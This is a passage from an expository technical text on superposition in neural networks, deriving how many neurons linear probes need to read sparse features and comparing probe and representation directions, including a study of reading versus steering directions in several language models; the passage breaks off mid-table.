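Ordinary meaning can also depend on how features are combined. Klindt and colleagues point out that adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. A layer that distinguishes the two scenes must contain something more, such as a feature for "blue triangle". That feature would be a function of the simpler ones, as XOR is.

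### When the older inference holds

A defender of the older inference could object that both geometric examples put too many features into two dimensions. This objection is correct in the important case where the representation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Linear representation then does guarantee linear accessibility, with no error and no need for sparsity.

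The proof constructs the probe. Subtracting from a_i its projection onto the span of the other representation vectors leaves a vector w. This vector is nonzero because a_i is not a linear combination of the others, and it is orthogonal to each of them, so a probe along w picks up no interference. Setting b_i = w/‖w‖² makes the response to a_i equal to 1.

In the earlier example with the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), interference raised the reading from 2 to 2.6. The construction gives the weights (0, 1.25) instead, and on the same activation vector, (2.2, 1.6), the reading is 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.

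Independence is also necessary if every feature is to be read exactly. If the vectors are dependent, some weighted sum of them, c₁a₁ + … + c_m a_m, is zero although the weights are not all zero. Any probe's responses must then satisfy the same relation:

c₁⟨b, a₁⟩ + … + c_m⟨b, a_m⟩ = 0

An exact probe for feature i outputs 1 on a_i and 0 on the other feature directions. Applying it to both sides of Σ c_j a_j = 0 gives c_i = 0, so a feature with a nonzero weight c_i cannot have an exact probe. In the 120-degree example, all the weights are 1, so none of the three features has an exact probe.

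A layer can contain both kinds of feature. For example, we could add a third neuron to the 120-degree layer and a fourth feature with the vector (1, 0, 1), leaving the other three vectors in the plane of the first two neurons. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would read the new feature exactly, but the original three would be no easier to read.

At most d vectors in d dimensions can be linearly independent, so the guarantee can't cover all m features once m exceeds d. In the notation used here, Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation exhibits superposition if the matrix AᵀA has no inverse, which happens exactly when the representation vectors are linearly dependent. By their definition, the older inference is fully valid for a layer if and only if the layer has no superposition. Klindt and colleagues instead use the term whenever some pair of vectors isn't orthogonal. By that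 definition, a linear probe can still recover every feature exactly from some layers in superposition, including the one with vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0).

The distinction also limits one theoretical argument for linear representation. Klindt and colleagues cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024), which assumes a particular model of how hidden variables generate the data. Under that model, if a network with a linear classifier reaches the lowest possible loss, its activations are a linear function of those variables. But Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also assumes as many variables as activation dimensions, and they think real networks have far more variables than dimensions.

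With more features than neurons, an approximate version of the claim can still hold. Suppose ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1, every other response ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ with j ≠ i is at most μ in size, feature values lie between −1 and 1, and at most k features are active. The interference is then at most kμ. For example, if μ = 0.015 and ten features are active, the error is at most 0.15. This version is probably closest to what Elhage and colleagues had in mind, since they describe features in superposition as almost orthogonal and expect nonlinear functions to filter out small amounts of noise. Accessibility is then a matter of degree, which depends on how many features are active and how many neurons are available to keep μ small.

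### Nonlinear representation

Garg and colleagues assume linear representation throughout and leave open when linear accessibility is possible without it. Answering this would help show whether a layer can arrange its features in subtler ways that the next layer can still use efficiently. They also suggest working out how many features the proposed alternatives to linear representation could hold, including the circular representation of weekdays and magnitude-based storage in recurrent networks.

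If the aim is only to detect yes/no features, a nonlinear layer can do remarkably well in principle. Number the features 1 to m, and let at most two be active. When features p and q are active, let the layer output the five coefficients of the polynomial

P(t) = 1/2 − (t − p)²(t − q)²

When only p is active, P(t) omits the second bracket, and when nothing is active, P(t) = 1/2 − 1. The probe for feature i has the weights (1, i, i², i³, i⁴), so its weighted sum is P(i), which equals 1/2 if feature i is active. Otherwise it is −1/2 or less, because the product of squares is a positive whole number. A threshold at 0 therefore detects every feature, and five neurons are enough for any m. By contrast, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of neurons in a linear representation has to grow with the number of features.

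The scheme is useless for measuring values, and fragile even for detecting whether a feature is active. With 100 features, the readings of inactive features go down to about −94 million, while the gap between active and inactive readings is only 1. Rounding errors that are tiny relative to the activations would be larger than that gap. A more useful result would give the number of features that a nonlinear layer can make linearly accessible to within a small error ε, using activations and weights of reasonable size, in an arrangement that a network could learn by training.

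## How many features linear probes can read from one layer

If a layer has a neuron for every feature, linear probes can read all of them exactly. Garg and colleagues study the harder case, where the layer has fewer neurons than features. They ask for the smallest number of neurons, d, that lets a layer represent m features linearly and lets linear probes recover each one within ε, on every k-sparse input with feature values between −1 and 1. They allow any choice of representation vectors and probe vectors, so the answer describes the best possible layer, and a trained layer may do worse.

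The answers are growth rates. O(k log m) means at most some constant times k log m, and Ω(k log m) means at least some constant times k log m. The constants may depend on ε, and they matter a great deal for layers of realistic size.

### Nonlinear readouts

If the readout can be any function, the problem belongs to compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. The system h = Az has d equations and m unknown feature values, so when m is larger than d, infinitely many lists z satisfy it. But as explained earlier, at most one of them is k-sparse if the list of all zeros is the only 2k-sparse list that A maps to zero.

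Random vectors in 2k dimensions already meet this condition, so uniqueness is cheap. Finding the list is harder. With a million features and ten active, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of features to try. Compressed sensing avoids this search with a method called ℓ1-minimisation or basis pursuit. Among all lists z′ with Az′ = h, it returns the one with the smallest value of

|z′₁| + |z′₂| + … + |z′_m|

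A computer can solve this efficiently as a linear programme.

In the earlier layer with representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), if only feature 3 is active, with value 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8). The lists of feature values that produce these activations are (0.6 − 0.6t, 0.8 − 0.8t, t) for any number t. Their absolute values add up to 1.4|1 − t| + |t|, which is smallest at t = 1, giving the true list (0, 0, 1). Minimising the sum of squares instead gives t = 1/2 and the list (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), in which all three features look active. Minimising squares amounts to applying a fixed set of linear probes, whereas ℓ1-minimisation is nonlinear.

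The method can also fail. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, the activations are (1, 1), but ℓ1-minimisation returns (0.25, 0, 1.25), because its absolute values add up to 1.5 and those of the true list, (1, 1, 0), add up to 2. A maps only the multiples of v = (0.6, 0.8, −1) to zero, so these are the only lists that can be added to the true list without changing the activations. The true list has the smallest sum if the absolute values of v's entries at the active features add up to less than those of its other entries, because adding a multiple of v then raises the sum at the inactive features by more than it can lower it at the active ones. This holds when only feature 3 is active, because 1 is less than 0.6 + 0.8, but it fails when features 1 and 2 are both active, because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 1.

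Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed in 2006 that a suitable A exists with

d = O(k log(m/k))

neurons. For that A, ℓ1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse list exactly. Random matrices work with high probability. The usual proof shows that they roughly preserve the length of every 2k-sparse list, a property called restricted isometry. According to Vompa, it is enough that the squared lengths change by less than about 41 per cent, and recovery then also tolerates a small amount of noise.

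### How many neurons are enough for linear probes

A linear readout stays the same whichever features are active, so it has to keep interference small for all of them at once. Garg and colleagues do this with nearly orthogonal representation vectors, which they also use as the probes (b_i = a_i).

Choose every entry of every a_i by tossing a coin, with heads giving 1/√d and tails −1/√d. Each vector then has length exactly 1. The inner product of two different vectors is the sum of d coin tosses, each worth 1/d or −1/d, so it is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on such sums, gives

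P( |⟨a_i, a_j⟩| ≥ μ ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of vectors. Summing the probability that each pair overlaps by μ or more shows that the chance of at least one such overlap is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). This bound is at most 1 when d is at least 4 log(m)/μ², so some sequence of coin tosses must give vectors whose overlaps are all below μ.

Now set μ = ε/k. With at most k interfering terms, the error is below kμ = ε. The number of neurons needed is at most

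d = 4k² log(m)/ε² = O(k² log m)

For fixed k and ε, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. With k = 10 and ε = 0.5, about 22,000 neurons are enough for a million features, and about 44,000 are enough for a trillion.

Because of the factor k², however, the number of features allowed falls sharply as more are active at once. With 4,096 neurons and ε = 0.5, the formula allows about 2 trillion features if three are active, about 28,000 if five are, and only 13 if ten are. In the last case, giving each feature its own neuron would be far better, since it would allow 4,096.

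### Why far fewer neurons are not enough

Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of vectors can reduce the factor k² by much, even if the probe vectors differ from the representation vectors. Allowing them to differ makes the proof harder, because a feature's probe can be orthogonal to another feature's representation vector even when the two features' representation vectors overlap. Proving that some representation vectors must overlap is therefore not enough.

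Suppose that a layer meets the error bound, and arrange all the responses in a table C with m rows and m columns, where C_ij = ⟨b_i, a_j⟩. The error bound has two consequences:

- If only feature i is active, with value 1, its reading is C_ii. The true value is 1, so C_ii is greater than 1 − ε.
- If k other features are active with value 1, the reading for feature i is the sum of k entries in row i. The true value is 0, so the sum lies between −ε and ε.

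Every row of the table is a weighted sum of the d rows of A, so the table also has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent.

The plan is to show that if d is too small, some row has at least 2k off-diagonal entries with absolute value greater than ε/k. At least k of these have the same sign. Switching on those k features produces a reading above ε or below −ε for an absent feature, which contradicts the second consequence.

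The main tool is a theorem that Noga Alon proved in 2003. Let D be a table with n rows and n columns, ones on the diagonal, and all other entries smaller than μ in size. If μ is between 1/√n and 1/2, then for some constant c > 0

rank(D) ≥ c log(n) / (μ² log(1/μ))

So a table that resembles the identity matrix can't have a very low rank. A short proof starts from an inequality that holds for every square table:

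(sum of the diagonal entries)² ≤ rank × (sum of the squares of all entries)

The diagonal of D sums to n and the squares of all its entries sum to at most n + n²μ², so its rank is at least n/(1 + nμ²). This bound is n/2 when μ is 1/√n, but for larger μ it never exceeds 1/μ², however large n is. Raising every entry to the power p recovers the dependence on n. The ones stay the same, and the other entries shrink to at most μ^p. Choosing p to be about log(n)/(2 log(1/μ)) brings them down to 1/√n, so the new table has rank at least n/2. If D has rank R, the new table's rank is at most the number of ways to choose p items from R with repetition. That number must therefore be at least n/2, which gives Alon's lower bound on R.

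The theorem also has uses outside neural networks. For example, Chawin and Haviv (2025) used it in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* to show that filling in the missing entries of certain tables is computationally hard.

Applied to the whole of C, Alon's theorem would guarantee only one large entry. This gives a lower bound of order log m, with no dependence on k. Garg and colleagues therefore apply it to every smaller table made from r = m/(4k + 1) of the features. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry turns the diagonal into ones and leaves the rank unchanged. If all the other entries were at most ε/k before this step, they are at most ε/(k(1 − ε)) after it. A table with such small entries needs a rank of at least

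c log(r) × ((1 − ε)k/ε)² / log((1 − ε)k/ε)

If d is below this number, every set of r features contains an interfering pair, meaning two features i and j for which C_ij or C_ji is larger than ε/k in absolute value.

We can count these pairs using a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem implies that if the dots have D lines each on average, some set of at least m/(D + 1) dots has no lines within it. Since every set of r dots contains a line, m/(D + 1) must be less than r, so D must exceed 4k. The graph therefore has more than 2km lines. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) sketches a similar argument for counting the large entries of such tables.

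Every line corresponds to at least one large entry in C. More than 2km large entries in m rows means that some row has at least 2k of them, which completes the contradiction. So d can't be below the number given by Alon's theorem, and

d = Ω( (k²/log k) log(m/k) )

When k is much smaller than m, this differs from the upper bound by a factor of about log k, ignoring constants. The number of neurons must therefore grow almost as fast as k² for linear probes, but only roughly in proportion to k for ℓ1-minimisation.

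### The condition on ε

Alon's theorem requires the off-diagonal entries not to be too small for the size of the table. For this reason Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for

ε > k^(3/2) √5 / √m

With a million features, the right-hand side is 0.07 at k = 10 and 2.24 at k = 100. An error bound above 1 is trivial because a probe that always returns 0 meets it, so the theorem doesn't cover k = 100. At ε = 0.5, it covers k up to 36. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction unimportant because they expect k to be of order log m, which is about 14 for a million features. Shi and colleagues include this assumption in the theorem, which they state for a fixed ε below 1/2 and a sufficiently large m.

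The inequality used in the proof of Alon's theorem gives a simpler bound without this restriction. In any row of C, the k largest positive entries off the diagonal add up to less than ε. Their squares therefore add up to less than ε², and any remaining positive entries are below ε/k. The same holds for the negative entries, so the squares off the diagonal add up to at most 2ε² + mε²/k². Dividing each row by its diagonal entry and applying the inequality gives, for ε = 0.5,

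d ≥ m / (3 + m/k²)

At k = 100, this is about 9,700 neurons. The bound grows as k² until k approaches √m, so only the extra factor log(m/k)/log k depends on the condition.

### Constants, thresholds and ReLU

Adding a constant to each probe doesn't help when feature values can be negative. Suppose a weighted sum L(z) plus a constant c₀ is within ε of z_i for every allowed list z. The list −z is also allowed, so c₀ − L(z) is within ε of −z_i. Subtracting the second reading from the first and halving the result gives L(z), which is therefore within ε of z_i without the constant.

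Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to yes/no features, for k below √m, even though the probe only needs to put its reading on the correct side of a threshold. We can rescale the probe for each feature i so that it responds to that feature with strength 1. Its reading is then 0 when nothing is active and 1 when only feature i is, so the threshold must be at least 0 and below 1.

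If d is too small, the argument from Alon's and Turán's theorems again finds a row with 2k large entries, each above 1/(k − 1) in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign. If they are positive, switching on those k features gives a reading above 1, which is a false alarm. If they are negative, switching on k − 1 of them together with feature i gives a reading below 0, so the probe misses feature i. Garg and colleagues write out only the positive case, with a cut-off of 1/k. The negative case needs the slightly higher cut-off of 1/(k − 1), which doesn't change the growth rate.

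Applying ReLU or another increasing function to the weighted sum doesn't avoid the limit either, because the function can't separate inputs that the sum doesn't. The result covers only a single weighted sum followed by such a function. A readout that combines several ReLU outputs is a small neural network, and Garg and colleagues leave its capacity open.

### Is "every k-sparse input" too strict?

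The lower bound depends on a worst-case input, in which k features that all interfere with some probe in the same direction are active together. Ordinary text may never contain that combination.

With random vectors, most combinations are much less harmful. Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. If k such overlaps have the same sign, they add up to about k/√d. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about √k/√d. Keeping the total below ε therefore requires about k²/ε² neurons when the signs are the same and about k/ε² when they are random.

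Vompa turns this estimate into a guarantee. His lemma makes these assumptions:

- Each representation vector is drawn independently and uniformly from all vectors of length 1, and the probes use the same vectors.
- The set of active features, at most k of them, is fixed in advance.
- Feature values lie between −1 and 1 and don't depend on the vectors.

If

d ≥ 2k log(2m/δ) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the interference is below (1 − α)ε in all m readings. Here α is the share of the permitted error set aside for noise in the activations. Setting aside half of it quadruples the number of neurons. With α and δ fixed, the requirement is O(k log m), which is linear in k.

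To prove the lemma, Vompa shows that the overlap U of two random vectors is no more spread out than a normal variable with variance 1/d, in the sense that the average of exp(λU) is at most exp(λ²/(2d)) for every λ. The interference in one reading is a sum of at most k such overlaps, each multiplied by a feature value. Once a_i is fixed, the overlaps are independent, so these averages multiply. It follows that the chance of the interference reaching size t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2k)). Adding this bound over m readings and requiring the total to be at most δ gives the lemma.

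Extending the proof to every set of active features brings back the factor k², because the same vectors must then work for all the sets. There are about (m/k)^k sets, up to a factor exponential in k, so the logarithm in the lemma grows from about log m to about k log(m/k). Multiplying by the k already in the formula gives a requirement of order k² log(m/k).

Vompa also ran simulations with 512 to 4,096 features, 64 to 512 neurons and 2 to 24 active features. In each trial, he drew random vectors and a random active set, set every active feature to 1, and recorded whether any reading's error exceeded the bound. He compared the failure rates with those predicted by a normal approximation to the interference, which is usually sharper than the lemma. The two agreed more closely as failures became rarer, down to the cut-off of 0.25 per cent mentioned earlier. These experiments confirm the calculation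 for random vectors but don't test whether a trained model's vectors behave like random ones.

The guarantee's main weakness is that it assumes random vectors. In a trained network, related features may have similar vectors and also tend to occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", and notes that this overlap can help a probe in familiar contexts but not with an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". If ten active features each overlap with an inactive one by 0.1, the inactive feature's reading is wrong by 1, however many neurons the layer has. Vompa acknowledges that nothing guarantees the uniform directions his theorem assumes, and he calls the connection to language models speculative.

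The failure probability is also an average over random draws of the vectors, while a trained network has only one set of vectors. If active sets are drawn independently of those vectors, a failure probability of 1 per cent means that about 1 per cent of active sets fail on average. Any particular set could still fail, and someone who can choose the inputs could look for the ones that do. A much lower failure probability requires relatively few extra neurons. For a million features, k = 10 and ε = 0.5, lowering it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the requirement from about 1,530 neurons to about 2,270.

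### Numbers for a million features

The table compares these results for m = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5. The high-probability bound assumes no noise and a failure probability of 0.01.

| Result | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| k log(m/k), for nonlinear readouts, without its constant | 115 | 920 |
| (k²/log k) log(m/k), for linear probes, without its constant | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear probes, every input: neurons certainly needed | 119 | 9,700 |
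| Linear probes, one active set fixed in advance: neurons that suffice | 1,500 | 15,300 |
| Linear probes, every input: neurons that suffice in the coin-toss construction | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

The last row gives the number of neurons at which suitable vectors are certain to exist. For a single round of coin tosses to succeed with probability 0.99, the calculation requires about 25,800 neurons at k = 10 and 2.6 million at k = 100. Either way, the construction is pointless at k = 100, because a million neurons could hold a million features with no interference. Extending Vompa's proof to every active set lowers the requirement to about 11,900 and 884,000 neurons, with the same failure probability. At k = 100, that is only about a ninth fewer than one neuron per feature.

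The figure of 119 comes from putting explicit numbers into the lower-bound proof. At k = 10, r is 24,390, and the off-diagonal entries after rescaling are at most 0.1. Squaring every entry reduces the off-diagonal ones to at most 0.01, and the inequality then implies that the squared table has rank at least 7,092. Squaring the entries of a table of rank d produces a table of rank at most d(d + 1)/2, so d must be at least 119. The figure of 9,700 comes from the simpler bound.

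The true minimum for every input is therefore between 119 and about 11,900 at k = 10. The theorems describe how the requirement grows, but they leave its size in this case uncertain by a factor of 100.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues quote the figures of 920 and 20,000 for k = 100. They conclude that a typical transformer layer, with 4,096 neurons, is wide enough for nonlinear recovery but much too narrow for linear recovery. Both figures are growth rates with the unknown constants set to 1:

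- 100 × log(1,000,000/100) ≈ 920
- (100²/log 100) × log(1,000,000/100) = 20,000

The second figure also leaves out ε and is outside the range that Garg and colleagues' theorem covers. The conclusion about linear probes still holds for ε = 0.5, because the simpler bound requires at least 9,700 neurons. The conclusion about nonlinear recovery is less certain, because a constant factor above about 4.5 would raise 920 above 4,096.

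With the high-probability bound, 4,096 neurons are enough for a million features if at most 26 are active at once, while the coin-toss construction allows only four. Whether linear probes could read most features in a real layer therefore depends heavily on k, the number of features active at once, which nobody has measured. The sparse autoencoders described earlier allowed 32 to 128 active features, but researchers chose those limits rather than measuring them.

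### Storing features and computing with them

These results are counts of the features that suitable probes could read, but each neuron in the next layer can act as only one probe. If 22,000 neurons stored a million features, a next layer of the same width could read only about 2 per cent of them at one feature per neuron. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers do more than extract individual features.

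A layer can compute with many features at once if each neuron takes input from many of them. Hänni and colleagues show how a single ReLU layer can determine, for every pair of m yes/no features, whether both are active. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. A linear probe for a particular pair averages the neurons that receive both of its features. There are about m²/2 pairs, but if at most a fixed number k of features are active at once, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √m/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed in a probe's output. This holds even when the input features are in superposition.

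The growth rate again hides large factors. When each input feature has its own input neuron, the number of ReLU neurons the construction needs is proportional to the eighth power of log m. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, this power alone is about 25 billion with base-2 logarithms.

A network that must be able to compute any chosen list of results faces a stricter limit, which Shi and colleagues attribute to Adler and Shavit (2024). Its weights have to encode which results appear and in what order, which takes on the order of M log M bits for M results. A network with a fixed number of layers, d neurons in each and limited precision has only about d² bits in its weights, so M can be at most of order d²/log d. For fixed k, the number of features that d neurons can store is much larger, growing exponentially with d.

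Several layers together could also carry out a nonlinear readout. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement step-by-step algorithms for recovering sparse lists. A language model could therefore use features packed too densely for linear probes to read, but the proof doesn't show that trained models do this.

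## Why a feature's representation vector and probe vector can differ

The coin-toss construction uses one vector per feature, both to represent the feature and to read it. Garg and colleagues point out that accurate reading doesn't require this. They illustrate the point with one feature for cats and one for happiness. A layer with two neurons could use these vectors:

a_cat = (1, 0), a_happy = (1, 1)

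b_cat = (1, −1), b_happy = (0, 1)

The representation vectors are only 45 degrees apart, but both readings are exact:

| Text | Activations | Cat reading | Happy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a cat, not happy | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Happy, no cat | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| About a happy cat | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

b_cat gives the second neuron a weight of −1, even though that neuron carries no information about cats. Happiness raises both neurons' activations equally, so subtracting the second from the first cancels the effect of happiness. A probe along a_cat would return 1 both for a text about a cat and for a happy text with no cat in it.

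The two vectors also have different effects when added to the activations. Adding a_cat raises the cat reading by 1 and doesn't change the happy reading. Adding b_cat raises the cat reading by 2 and lowers the happy reading by 1, because b_cat = (1, −1) = 2a_cat − a_happy. Adding a smaller multiple of b_cat still lowers the happy reading by half as much as it raises the cat reading.

Adding a_i changes the reading of feature j by ⟨b_j, a_i⟩, and adding b_i changes it by ⟨b_j, b_i⟩. If the probes are accurate, ⟨b_j, a_i⟩ is small whenever i and j differ, but ⟨b_j, b_i⟩ can be large.

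### What accurate reading requires

As before, each probe vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but two representation vectors may overlap, and so may two probe vectors.

Stretching the activation space can change the angle between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector. Suppose the first neuron's output becomes ten times as large, and every probe's weight on it becomes a tenth as large. The vectors are now a_cat = (10, 0), a_happy = (10, 1), b_cat = (0.1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1). All the readings are the same as before, but the two representation vectors are less than 6 degrees apart, and a_cat and b_cat are 84 degrees apart.

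Garg and colleagues' Proposition 9 extends this to layers with more features than neurons. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1, O(k² log m) neurons are enough for linear probes to recover m features within ε on every k-sparse input, with vectors that satisfy all of the following, up to terms that vanish as k grows:

- The cosine of the angle between a_i and b_i is at most δ in size, so a feature's own two vectors are almost orthogonal.
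- The cosine between a_i and a_j is at least 1 − δ for every pair of features, so all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction.
- The cosine between b_i and b_j is also at least 1 − δ.

The proof starts from m + 2 vectors of length 1 whose overlaps are all below some small μ, which coin tosses can supply. Call them c₁ to c_m, a\* and b\*, and set

a_i = c_i + λa\* and b_i = c_i + λb\*, with λ = √(1/δ − 1)

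Every representation vector contains the same multiple of a\*, and every probe vector the same multiple of b\*. Multiplying out gives

⟨b_i, a_j⟩ = ⟨c_i, c_j⟩ + λ⟨c_i, a\*⟩ + λ⟨b\*, c_j⟩ + λ²⟨b\*, a\*⟩

When i and j differ, all four inner products are below μ, so the response is below (1 + λ)²μ. When i = j, the first term is 1 and the others add up to less than (1 + λ)²μ. With at most k active features the error is therefore below k(1 + λ)²μ, and choosing μ = ε/(k(1 + λ)²) brings it below ε. (Garg and colleagues print 1 + λ² in place of (1 + λ)² at this step, which isn't quite small enough, but their count of neurons uses the right factor.)

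Each vector's squared length is about 1 + λ² = 1/δ. The inner product of a_i and b_i is about 1, so their cosine is about δ. The inner product of a_i and a_j is about λ², so their cosine is about 1 − δ.

The growth rate leaves out a factor of (1 + λ)⁴. For δ = 0.1 this is 256, which would turn the 22,000 neurons of the earlier example into more than 5 million, for only a million features. But adding just two neurons can achieve the same result without this multiplication. The vectors c_i stay in the original neurons. The first extra neuron has the entry λ in every representation vector and 0 in every probe, and the second has 0 in every representation vector and λ in every probe. Then ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ equals ⟨c_i, c_j⟩ exactly, and the angles are as strange as before.

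In this version, the first extra neuron outputs λ times the sum of all the feature values, and no probe uses it. The second always outputs 0, so the probes' weights on it make no difference. A trained probe would be unlikely to have such a weight, because ridge regression penalises it and it doesn't improve accuracy. Noise is another reason to avoid long probe vectors. If each neuron has independent noise of size σ, the reading has noise of size σ‖b_i‖. A large shared component in the representation vectors is easier to imagine in a real network, since it doesn't affect the probes' readings.

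### When one direction is enough

The strange arrangements need long vectors. In Proposition 11, Garg and colleagues assume that no representation or probe vector is longer than some γ ≥ 1, and that the probes recover every feature within ε. Then the cosine between a_i and b_i is at least

(1 − ε)/γ²

and the cosine between the representation vectors of two different features, or between their probe vectors, is at most

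εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

The lower bound holds because ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ is above 1 − ε and the product of the two vectors' lengths is at most γ². For the upper bound, a_i points roughly along b_i, which is nearly orthogonal to a_j, so a_i can't be close to a_j.

If γ = 1 and ε shrinks towards 0, a feature's two vectors coincide and different features have orthogonal vectors. This is the familiar picture of one direction per feature. The guarantee weakens quickly away from that limit:

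| Longest vector, γ | Error bound, ε | Largest angle between a_i and b_i | Smallest angle between a_i and a_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 8° | 81° |
| 1 | 0.1 | 26° | 57° |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60° | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.1 | 77° | no guarantee |

The lengths also depend on the features' units. Measuring a feature in units half as large doubles its values, which halves its representation vector and doubles its probe vector. A bound on both lengths is therefore meaningful only if the scale of the feature values is fixed. Here, the values range from −1 to 1.

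### From probe weights to activation patterns

Neuroscientists met the same distinction when they trained linear decoders on brain recordings to find which parts of the brain carried the signal. A decoder's weights are an unreliable map of where the signal is. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) explains that a decoder often gives weight to a source with no relevant signal because that source helps cancel correlated noise. This is why b_cat gives weight to the second neuron. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* (2024) warns that biological readings of such weights can be severely misleading.

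Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) gave a remedy in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Let V be the covariance matrix of the activations over all inputs. For a probe with weights w, the matching activation pattern is

p = Vw / ⟨w, Vw⟩

Each entry of Vw is the covariance of one neuron's output with the probe's reading, and ⟨w, Vw⟩ is the variance of the reading. Each entry of p is therefore a slope, which is how much that neuron's output rises, on average, when the reading rises by 1. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* (2026) describes this as turning a "backward" model, which works from the data to the cause, into a "forward" model of how the cause shows up in the data.

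If the two features in the cat example vary independently, Vb_cat is a multiple of (1, 0), so it no longer has the misleading weight on the second neuron, and p is exactly a_cat.

The result is less clean when features occur together. If h = Az and the probe for feature i is exact, then

Vb_i = Σ_j cov(z_i, z_j) a_j

where cov(z_i, z_j) is the covariance of the two features' values. The pattern is the representation vector of feature i plus a share of every feature that correlates with it. If texts about cats also tend to be happy, with a covariance half as large as the variance of the cat feature, the pattern is a_cat + ½a_happy = (1.5, 0.5). Haufe and colleagues' formula removes the effect of noise cancellation, but it can't tell what a feature contributes by itself from what usually accompanies it.

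The difference of class means has the same weakness. For a yes/no feature with an exact linear probe, it is in fact the same vector as the pattern. A similar relation holds for linear discriminant analysis even if the probe isn't exact and the layer doesn't represent its features linearly. Write g for the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, C for the covariance within the classes, and π for the share of inputs that have the feature. The total covariance is the part within the classes plus the part between them:

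V = C + π(1 − π)ggᵀ

The discriminant weights are w = C⁻¹g, so

Vw = g + π(1 − π)g⟨g, C⁻¹g⟩ = (1 + π(1 − π)⟨g, C⁻¹g⟩) g

The bracket is a positive number, so the pattern for the discriminant weights points along the difference of means. Taking the difference of means therefore gives the direction of the representation vector, while discriminant analysis gives the probe vector. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* (2021) applied Haufe and colleagues' formula to discriminant weights to work out which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder.

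The angle between the two vectors can be large. In the earlier two-neuron example of discriminant analysis, it is 70 degrees, because the weights (0.2, 2) are almost entirely on the second neuron, while the difference of means (0.8, 0.2) is mostly on the first.

### Encoder and decoder weights

A sparse autoencoder learns both a probe vector and a representation vector for each feature. The encoder weights estimate the feature's value from the activations, so they act as the probe vector. The decoder weights rebuild the activations from the estimated values, so they act as the representation vector. The two vectors usually differ after training. Garg and colleagues report that this has caused confusion about which is the feature's "true" direction, and argue that a feature has two directions.

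That answer seems right for an autoencoder whose features match the layer's. The decoder vector is then the natural choice for steering and for finding which features resemble each other, and the encoder vector is the natural choice for detection. An autoencoder that forces the two vectors to be equal would have trouble with the cat example. With (1, 0) as the encoder vector for cats, a happy text and a text about a cat both give a sum of 1, and no later nonlinear step that uses only this sum can separate them.

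The encoder's weights don't exactly match probe vectors, because they only need to give usable readings after the encoder's nonlinear steps. Proposition 9 shows that the two directions can differ in principle, but not why they differ in a given autoencoder, where imperfect training is another possible cause.

### Directions for reading and for steering

If the difference of means is close to a representation vector and the discriminant weights are close to a probe vector, the difference of means should be better for steering and the discriminant weights better for reading. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using a layer a little before the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it.

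They didn't compare just the two vectors. They tried a whole range between them, given by

(C + λI)⁻¹g

scaled to length 1. A small λ gives something close to discriminant weights, and a large λ gives the difference of means. They measured λ in multiples of τ, the average variance of a neuron within the classes, and used 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ as well as the difference of means itself.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They measured how well each direction read the feature by its AUROC on held-out texts. To test steering, they added each direction to the activations and measured how far it shifted the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive words over negative ones. Adding more of a direction increases both the shift and the side effects, so they compared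 all directions at strengths that produced the same small change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

Reading worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and feature, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best at larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. When the test was repeated at ten layers, the best λ was smaller for reading than for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, feature and layer.

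It is less clear how much the choice of direction matters. In the main runs, the probe texts differed from the steering prompts. For sentiment, the probe texts were up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt was the review's first 24 words and an unfinished sentence. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matched texts. The last two columns of the table give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect of the difference of means.

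| Feature and model | Best AUROC, main runs | Steering at λ = τ, main runs | Steering at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
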